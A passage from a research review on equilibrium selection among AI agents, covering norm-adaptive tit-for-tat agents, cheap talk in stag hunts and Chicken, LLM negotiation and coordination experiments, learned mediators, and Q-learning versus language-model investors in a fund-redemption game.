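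The tit-for-tat agents did well in cross-play when they shared a norm. Those that maximised the sum of both players' payoffs averaged 3.87 and 0.97, close to their self-play averages of 3.97 and 1.01, and inequity-averse agents got 2 each in both cross-play and self-play. When the norms differed, both players averaged 0.00, regardless of which player held which norm. One agent chose Bach and the other Stravinsky for all 100 rounds. Neither agent treated the other's choice as defection, and they had no other way to respond to it.

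In the Bach or Stravinsky game, Stastny and colleagues discarded the agents that were trained to maximise the sum of payoffs but learned the equal outcome instead. Developers who missed this would have deployed agents with the wrong norm, so failures between developers who agree on a norm may be more common than the results suggest.

In the modified Coin Game, LOLA produced mostly egalitarian agents. Stastny and colleagues labelled those slightly closer to the highest total payoff "utilitarian", but the two groups were so similar that pairing them caused little additional failure. They also discarded LOLA runs in which neither agent learned to collect coins, and they chose the training settings that gave the best self-play results. The tit-for-tat agents therefore give clearer evidence about differing norms.

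### Separating disagreement from defection

Stastny and colleagues propose norm-adaptive policies, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. Their modified tit-for-tat agent has a set of acceptable welfare functions and starts by following one of them. If it detects that its partner is following a different welfare function, it draws again from its own set. It checks for defection, and punishes any it finds, only after ruling out this kind of disagreement.

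Suppose two such agents both accept the sum and the inequity-averse function in the Bach or Stravinsky game, and each detects a mismatch after one round. Each time they redraw, they have an even chance of matching, so they lose one round on average before settling. Half the pairs settle on Bach and half on Stravinsky, which gives average payoffs close to 3 and 1.5. If one agent accepts only a single norm, the flexible agent redraws until it adopts that norm, but redrawing can't help if the agents accept no norm in common.

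The results in the modified Coin Game were less tidy. These are the normalised scores for each pairing, with one agent's accepted norms in the rows and the other's in the columns:

| | Sum only | Inequity-averse only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum only** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Inequity-averse only** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Flexibility greatly improved the worst pairing, in which an inflexible row agent maximised the sum and an inflexible column agent was inequity-averse. This pair scored 0.12. Making the column agent flexible raised the score to 0.69, and making the row agent flexible instead raised it to 0.91. With the norms swapped, two inflexible agents scored 0.92, and making the row agent flexible lowered the score to 0.85. That drop may be noise, but the gap between 0.12 and 0.92 is much less likely to be. Averaging the two inflexible pairings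 would give 0.52 and hide that gap.

### Why it may matter who holds which norm

A bound in the paper's appendix may help to explain the gap, although it needs a correction. Suppose player 1 follows norm w, player 2 follows norm w′, and each norm describes a Nash equilibrium. Player 2 is then playing its part in the w′ equilibrium. Player 1 can't do better against it than by playing the other part, so its cross-play payoff is at most what it would get under w′. By the same reasoning, player 2 gets at most what it would get under w:

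V₁(cross-play) ≤ V₁(w′) and V₂(cross-play) ≤ V₂(w).

Stastny and colleagues state a stronger bound, that each player gets at most the smaller of its payoffs under the two norms, but this follows only when each player brings the norm that favours itself. If player 1 insists on Bach and player 2 on Stravinsky, they can get at most 2 and 1 respectively. If each brings the norm that favours the other, the limits are 4 and 2. No pair can reach both limits at once, so the equilibrium conditions do not rule out a very good outcome.

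The stronger bound fails if player 1 starts with Stravinsky but switches permanently to Bach once player 2 chooses it, and player 2 always chooses Bach. They choose differently in the first round, and in every later round player 1 earns 4 and player 2 earns 1. Player 1 therefore averages almost 4, although the stronger bound would limit it to 2. Player 1's policy still belongs to a Stravinsky equilibrium, because a partner that earns 2 a round there would earn only 1 after triggering the switch.

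This would fit the Coin Game results if the row agent is the one that gains more when the pair maximises the sum. In the pairing that scored 0.12, each agent would be insisting on the norm that favours itself, while in the pairing that scored 0.92, each would be following the norm that favours the other. Punishment could widen the gap between the two scores, because tit-for-tat punishes departures from the agent's norm only when the partner gains by them. Stastny and colleagues found that agents in this game sometimes mistook a partner's norm-following for defection and punished it.

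The bound allows generous pairs to succeed but doesn't guarantee it. In the draft's Bach or Stravinsky experiment, mismatched pairs got nothing in either role, since two agents that each defer to the other fail to coordinate just as reliably as two that insist. Counting how often agents punish each other in each role would directly test the explanation for the Coin Game.

Punishment can also make a disagreement permanent. Stastny and colleagues prove that some agents are optimal under their own norms but eventually earn no more than their partner's harshest punishment allows when that partner follows a different norm. The agents in the proof punish any departure from their norm forever. In the Bach or Stravinsky game, player 1's harshest punishment is to keep choosing Bach and player 2's is to keep choosing Stravinsky, so once both have started punishing, they never choose the same option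 again.

### The cost of being flexible

A flexible agent avoids this kind of deadlock, but a stubborn partner can take advantage of it. In the March 2021 draft, Stastny and colleagues illustrate the tradeoff with a simple protocol. Each agent announces which norms it accepts, and the pair draws one at random from those they have in common. If they have none in common, each follows a default policy. The payoffs in the Bach or Stravinsky game were:

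| Player 1 accepts | Player 2 accepts sum only | Player 2 accepts inequity-averse only | Player 2 accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum only** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Inequity-averse only** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Both** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If both players accept both norms, player 1 can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by accepting only the sum norm, and player 2 can raise its payoff from 1.5 to 2 by accepting only the inequity-averse norm. Mutual flexibility is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, but if both players restrict themselves in this way, they get nothing. The developers thus face another bargaining problem when they decide how flexible to make their agents. In a pure coordination problem, by contrast, accepting every option never lowers a player's payoff, because the player has no favourite.

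An agent does better by accepting both norms only if the other agent is likely enough to insist on one. Suppose player 2 accepts only the inequity-averse norm with probability r and accepts both otherwise. Player 1 gets 4(1 − r) on average if it insists on the sum and 2r + 3(1 − r) if it accepts both, so accepting both is better when r is above one third. The same threshold applies to player 2 when it faces a player 1 that may insist on the sum. A developer that expects most other agents to accept both norms therefore has a reason to build one that insists on its preferred norm.

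These experiments also simplify the problem. Stastny and colleagues assume that both agents have the same accurate model of the game, including each other's rewards, but real developers may not share this information and may have reasons to misreport it. Their norm-adaptive agents also choose from a short list of norms written in advance. If developers list different norms, the agents could still have no norm in common.

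### Language-model agents with different objectives

Later experiments with language models are closer to realistic bargaining, but they don't isolate normative disagreement as cleanly. In *Sharing the Road* (2026), language-model agents bargained over road space in traffic that mixed human-driven and automated vehicles. The agents reached agreement in 31.85% of trials when both had aggressive objectives and in 99.26% when both had fairness-oriented ones. Negotiations between fairness-oriented agents were also shorter, averaging 1.10 rounds instead of 3.77.

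When only one agent was fair, the agreement rate again depended on which one. It was 83.70% when only the agent for the automated vehicles was fair, and 54.81% when only the agent for the human-driven vehicles was. These trials mainly measure what happens when one side is more willing to give way, because an aggressive objective isn't a rival idea of fairness.

Aggressive pairs also agreed less often when traffic density was equal on both sides (6.67% of cases) than when it was unequal (35.00%). An even split, seemingly the natural compromise when density is equal, does not lead to agreement if neither agent will accept it.

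Agents that converge on an equal split can still do badly. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of negotiating language models requested identical amounts of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds. In 48.8% of those rounds, the pair could have achieved a better outcome, often because their projects had different needs and an unequal division would have served them better. The agents had found a norm they could both accept, but they hadn't exchanged enough information about their needs to use it well. Stastny and colleagues' agents couldn't fail this way because they already knew each other's rewards.

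## Communication and mediators among language-model agents

Agents that favour different equilibria might avoid some of these failures by talking before they act. Dafoe and colleagues argue for communication using the stag hunt from the worked example. They note that in some games each player only needs to know what the other wants, because only one outcome is then reasonable. A stag hunt is harder, since both players can know every payoff and still not know which equilibrium the other expects. But if one says "Stag" and the other believes it, the listener does best by hunting stag, and so does the speaker. They call such an announcement self-committing, following the economist Joseph Farrell.

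Talk helps less when the players prefer different equilibria. In Dafoe and colleagues' version of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each gets 1 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. Each driver therefore has reason to announce "straight" and to ignore the other's announcement. If one driver can visibly commit to going straight, the other must choose between 0.5 for swerving and 0 for crashing. This selects the equilibrium in which the other driver swerves, but if both commit, they crash.

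Dafoe and colleagues also discuss institutions, meaning sets of rules that structure behaviour. Some institutions, such as the convention of driving on a particular side of the road, only select an equilibrium. Others change the game itself, for instance by changing the payoffs.

They also worry that AI systems deployed early could unintentionally lock in a poor equilibrium, because cooperation relies on vocabularies, norms and protocols that are already in place. Moving to a better equilibrium is often harder than sustaining it, because agents have no experience of how well it would work. In the worked game, for example, agents that have always played safe have never seen a partner hunt.

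### When an announcement carries information

Robert Aumann objected to this use of talk in 1990. A player who means to play safe may still want its partner to hunt. It will then say "Stag" too, so the listener learns nothing from the message. In his example, h = 9, c = 8, m = 7 and g = 0. A safe player gets 8 if its partner hunts and only 7 otherwise. The threshold belief is 7/8, so the listener also needs to be very confident that its partner will hunt before hunting itself.

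A player who will hunt gains h − g by persuading its partner to hunt, while one who will play safe gains c − m. The objection therefore applies when c is greater than m. In the game that Dafoe and colleagues use, c and m are both 0, so a safe player gains nothing by misleading its partner.

Suppose a listener in that game thinks 30% of players will hunt, and that all of them say "Stag". If a share s of the safe players say it too, the listener's belief on hearing the word rises to

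0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7s).

This exceeds the threshold of 0.545 as long as s is below about 0.36. If c rose to 0.5, s would have to be below about 0.18, but every safe player would then have a reason to say "Stag". If they all did, the belief would stay at 0.3 and the listener would play safe.

In a 1996 survey of cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs, Farrell and Matthew Rabin acknowledged the force of Aumann's argument but still expected talk to help. One reason is that in Aumann's argument the speaker has already decided what to do. An undecided speaker who expects to be believed does best by hunting, because h is greater than c. Gary Charness's experiments with people, published in 2000, fit this explanation. Messages helped a great deal when people sent them before choosing an action, and much less when they chose first.

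### A one-word channel

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) tested cheap talk among large language models. Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 played a four-player stag hunt. If all four hunted, each got 10 points. Otherwise, those who hunted got nothing and those who chose the safe option got 3 each. In one version, each model could first broadcast a single word to the group.

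| Group | Hunting rate without messages | Hunting rate with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 0.0% | 48.3% |
| Two pairs, each from one model family | 52.2% | 50.0% |

The mixed group failed without messages, as risk dominance would suggest. Hunting is worthwhile only if there is at least a 30% chance that all three partners hunt, so if they choose independently and are equally likely to hunt, each must hunt with probability at least 0.67. Against three partners who flip coins, hunting earns 1.25 on average and playing safe earns 3. With messages, the models quickly settled on the word "stag", which made up 73% of messages in cooperative rounds. Words such as "together" worked less well, perhaps because they don't name an action.

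The size of the effect is uncertain because the published figures conflict. With messages, the paired groups earned 30.0 points with no variation, and their reported hunting rate was 50%. Three rounds of joint hunting would produce exactly that score, but with a hunting rate of 100%. Ten rounds of joint safety would also produce it, but with a rate of 0%. The paper's rules specify three rounds, while its prompt specifies ten. Counting each message as a decision alongside each action may have halved the reported rates, in which case the true rates with messages would be about 97% and 100%. Madmoun and Lahlou also do not report the number of runs for this game.

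Besides having a channel, each model in the communicating groups read, before sending any messages, that its goal was to help the group coordinate so as to get the best outcome for itself. A fairer comparison would give the silent groups similar encouragement. The experiment also doesn't test Aumann's objection, because a player who chooses the safe action always gets 3 and so gains nothing by deceiving the others.

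Madmoun and Lahlou come closer to that situation in a public goods game with punishment. Each of four players receives 20 tokens and can contribute some to a pot, which is multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. A contributed token returns only 0.4 tokens to each player, including its contributor, so every player wants the others to contribute, whatever it plans to do itself. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered average payoffs from 184.4 to 127.5, because agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. With a multiplier of 4, messages raised contributions to 100% and payoffs rose slightly. Each contributed token then returns a full token to its contributor, so players lose nothing by contributing and their interests no longer conflict.

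### Mediators that learn when to intervene

A mediator can also help agents coordinate. In *Learning to Mediate Equilibrium Selection in LLM Games*, Liu, Riemer and colleagues trained a separate controller to decide when to intervene in games between language models. The controller learns by reinforcement learning, and its only reward is the group's welfare, with no adjustment for individual games. It has no access to the players' internal workings.

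The learned controller has two versions. One uses PPO, a policy gradient algorithm that can credit an intervention for effects that appear several rounds later. The other is a contextual bandit, which considers only the current round's reward. In classical matrix games, the PPO controller did significantly better than either never intervening or always intervening, and it matched the mid-performing hand-written mediators. The bandit did worse than PPO in social dilemmas, where an early intervention can affect later trust, but it matched the rule-based mediators in a price competition game where each round gives a useful reward.

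Both controllers learned to intervene mainly in games where the models had trouble coordinating, and to stay passive where the models managed by themselves. This is useful in a stag hunt, because a group that is already hunting stag needs no help. But the controllers transferred poorly to different prompts. One beat the best rule-based mediator when the prompt suited it, but lost that advantage under other prompts. It may therefore have learned to influence models given particular instructions, rather than to move players from one equilibrium to another in general.

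Training on welfare alone also requires choosing a welfare function. The choice hardly matters in a symmetric stag hunt, where both players prefer joint hunting, but in a bargaining problem it could make the mediator favor one side of a normative disagreement.

Other mediators change what agents know or what they are paid. In *Integrated Design and Governance of Agentic AI Systems through Adaptive Information Modulation* (2024), a learned governor controls how much information about past play and context each language-model agent receives, but doesn't change the payoffs. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) study a mediator that can make payments but doesn't know the agents' payoffs and sees only how each game ends.

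A mediator may be able to steer agents with a promise that it never has to pay out. If a mediator in the worked game promises 1.3 to anyone who hunts alone, a lone hunter ends up with 0.1 instead of −1.2. Hunting is then better than playing safe whatever the partner does, so both agents hunt and the mediator pays nothing. A mediator that has to discover the payoffs must make some payments while it learns. Yorulmaz and Başar prove that the average payment over T rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/8) or faster. At the slowest rate this allows, halving the average payment takes 256 times as many rounds. Their mediator steers the agents towards the equilibrium it prefers, which is good for them only if the mediator's goal is good for them.

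### Investors that learn and investors that reason

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, compared language models with trial-and-error learners in a game about a mutual fund. Thirty investors each choose whether to redeem a share now or stay, while another 20 always stay. Redeeming pays 1. If W investors redeem, staying pays

2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W),

where θ measures the strength of the economy. The fraction falls as W rises because the fund has to sell assets at a discount to pay those who leave.

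Staying is therefore like hunting the stag in a stag hunt. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody redeems but only about 0.79 if the other 29 do. Everyone staying and everyone redeeming are both equilibria when θ is between 0.5 and 0.77. Below that range everyone should redeem, and above it everyone should stay.

The trial-and-error investors used Q-learning, which estimates each action's payoff in each situation. After each choice, the estimate moved a tenth of the way towards the payoff received. Anand and colleagues ran 25 training runs of 500,000 episodes, with random exploration becoming rarer. The language-model investors were all copies of DeepSeek's R1-0528. Each copy received the same prompt in a separate call, with the randomness setting at zero, and the researchers ran the experiment three times.

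| Condition | Q-learning investors | Language-model investors |
|---|---|---|
| θ known, no default | All switch from redeeming to staying at about θ = 0.56 | Agree outside the range with two equilibria but split within it |
| Fund may default | Keep redeeming up to about θ = 0.85 | Almost unchanged |
| Noisy private signals about θ | Redeem more often than theory predicts | Switch near the predicted cutoff |

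The Q-learners switched actions at the value of θ where an investor would be indifferent between investing and not investing if every other investor decided by flipping a coin. They chose the risk-dominant equilibrium, as did the networks trained across random games.

In their written reasoning, the language models usually gave the correct threshold, the number of redemptions at which staying stops being worthwhile, but they disagreed about what the others would do. At θ = 0.55, models stayed if they expected everyone to choose the efficient outcome. They redeemed if they expected others to be cautious, treated both actions as equally likely, or planned for the worst case.

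With default risk, staying pays its full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise, so the average payoff is the same as before. Language-model investors compared averages and hardly changed their behaviour, but Q-learning investors often redeemed even when staying was better regardless of what the others did.

This happens because a run of bad luck can stop a Q-learner from gathering the evidence that would correct its estimate. At θ = 0.8, staying pays 1.6 on average if everyone stays. Five defaults in a row lower an investor's estimate from 1.6 to 0.94, below the 1 that redeeming pays. The chance of this is only about one in 3,000, but training lasts long enough for it to happen. The investor then redeems except when it explores, and it explores less and less. Each investor that leaves also makes staying less attractive to the rest. Learning together therefore helped these agents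 coordinate, but sometimes on an outcome that wasn't an equilibrium.

With private signals, each investor sees a slightly inaccurate value of θ. Game theorists call this a global game, and it has a single equilibrium in which every investor redeems if their signal is below the same cutoff, here about 0.57. The language models all reasoned in terms of such a cutoff. In the run examined at θ = 0.55, 16 of the 30 redeemed, while the theory predicts about 21 (roughly 70%). One run is too few to tell whether that gap is meaningful.

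### What these tests measure

Language models have been trained on text about the stag hunt, bank runs and global games. Anand and colleagues argue that the split among their investors is inconsistent with the models simply retrieving a known solution. But the literature contains several rival answers, including payoff dominance, risk dominance and planning for the worst case, and copies that retrieved different answers would also split. Some of the models explicitly recognised the version with private signals as a global game, and the standard textbook answer for that version is unique. Good coordination there may partly reflect training on the same material.

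Wording also affects the result. When Anand and colleagues removed the references to a fund and called the choices Action A and Action B, more models expected the efficient outcome and fewer redeemed. They suggest that financial language may trigger caution the models acquired in training. A version that described the fund in ordinary language, without equations, gave results close to the original. The payoffs were essentially the same throughout, so a theory based only on payoffs can't explain the change.

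Most of these agents also have fixed weights and adapt only by reading what has happened so far, so the basins of attraction described for learning agents don't directly apply. Text can still change their expectations a lot. In another of Madmoun and Lahlou's experiments, models played simpler games before the public goods game and received written lessons about them from another model. Their average payoff was 153.6, compared with 211.7 for models that played no earlier games. When neutral advice replaced the lessons, the average rose to 251.1. The lessons had warned that cooperation tends to collapse, and many agents cited this as a reason not to try cooperating.

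*Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) is an exception because it fine-tunes language models on classic games, including the stag hunt and Chicken. In one test, a fine-tuned model played with an unmodified one. With two rounds of communication, the pairs reached the intended outcomes in all the games in at least one version of the test. Experiments like this are closer to those with learning agents, although the models still start with knowledge from their training text.

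### Can agents trained against a fixed world select good equilibria?

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that the usual way of building AI is badly suited to equilibrium selection. They define cooperation as the process by which a society selects beneficial equilibria and avoids harmful ones, rather than as a skill that a single system can have in isolation. They call an approach to AI solipsistic if it assumes that the world doesn't respond to the system, that conditions after release match those in training, and that other agents are just part of the environment. Independent learning makes the last assumption.

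They argue that people, institutions and other AI systems will adapt to a deployed system, so its performance in training poorly predicts its performance afterwards. The more aggressively it exploits patterns in old data, the more reason others have to change those patterns. Deployment can also push a group from one basin of attraction into another. Trivedi and colleagues measure this risk as the welfare of the old equilibrium minus that of the new one. In the worked game, a pair that moves from hunting to safety loses 2 if welfare is the sum of payoffs.

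For example, suppose 60 of 100 agents are hunting. This is above the threshold, so the population is heading towards joint hunting. A developer then adds 11 agents trained on older records in which only half the population hunted. Playing safe was the better response to that population, so the new agents play safe. The share of hunters falls to 60/111, or 0.541, which is below the threshold, and the whole population now heads towards playing safe.

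The stag hunt also limits part of the argument. The proof that exploitation undermines itself assumes that other agents' adaptations hurt the deployed system. In a stag hunt, an agent that hunts stag more often leads its partner to do the same, which helps them both. If the training records come from a population that mostly hunts stag, an agent trained on them will learn to hunt stag and reinforce the good equilibrium. Training against a fixed world tends to preserve whatever equilibrium the data came from, good or bad. This tendency supports the worry about lock-in more directly than the claim that such agents are unlikely to cooperate.

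Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a very capable system couldn't predict how others will adapt, because predictions change the behaviour they describe, new systems create situations with no precedent, and there are too many possible interactions to model. They add that even a perfect forecast wouldn't give one system the legitimacy to choose an outcome for everyone else. Some prediction does help, at least in small games. Meta-MAPG's agents reached joint hunting more often because they anticipated their partners' learning, although this was while they trained with partners that were actually learning.

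Trivedi and colleagues also consider the objection that developers can train cooperation like any other capability. They reply that coordination between finished systems is valuable but leaves open what those systems should train against, since the world will respond to them. The one-word experiment provides some evidence for the objection. Its models learned mostly from fixed text, yet they coordinated better once they could talk, probably because that text contains many human conventions for reaching agreement. This evidence is limited because the models needed a communication channel and their interests were closely aligned.

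The fund experiment gives mixed evidence. Language models without a shared signal failed to coordinate, as one would expect from the position paper. Q-learners that had adapted to one another coordinated well, but sometimes on a worse outcome, so training among adaptive partners doesn't guarantee a good equilibrium. The two kinds of investor also differ in too many other ways for the experiment to isolate the effect of training against a fixed world. A more direct test would train the same model once against fixed records and once against partners that keep learning, then place both versions in a population that could still settle on either equilibrium.
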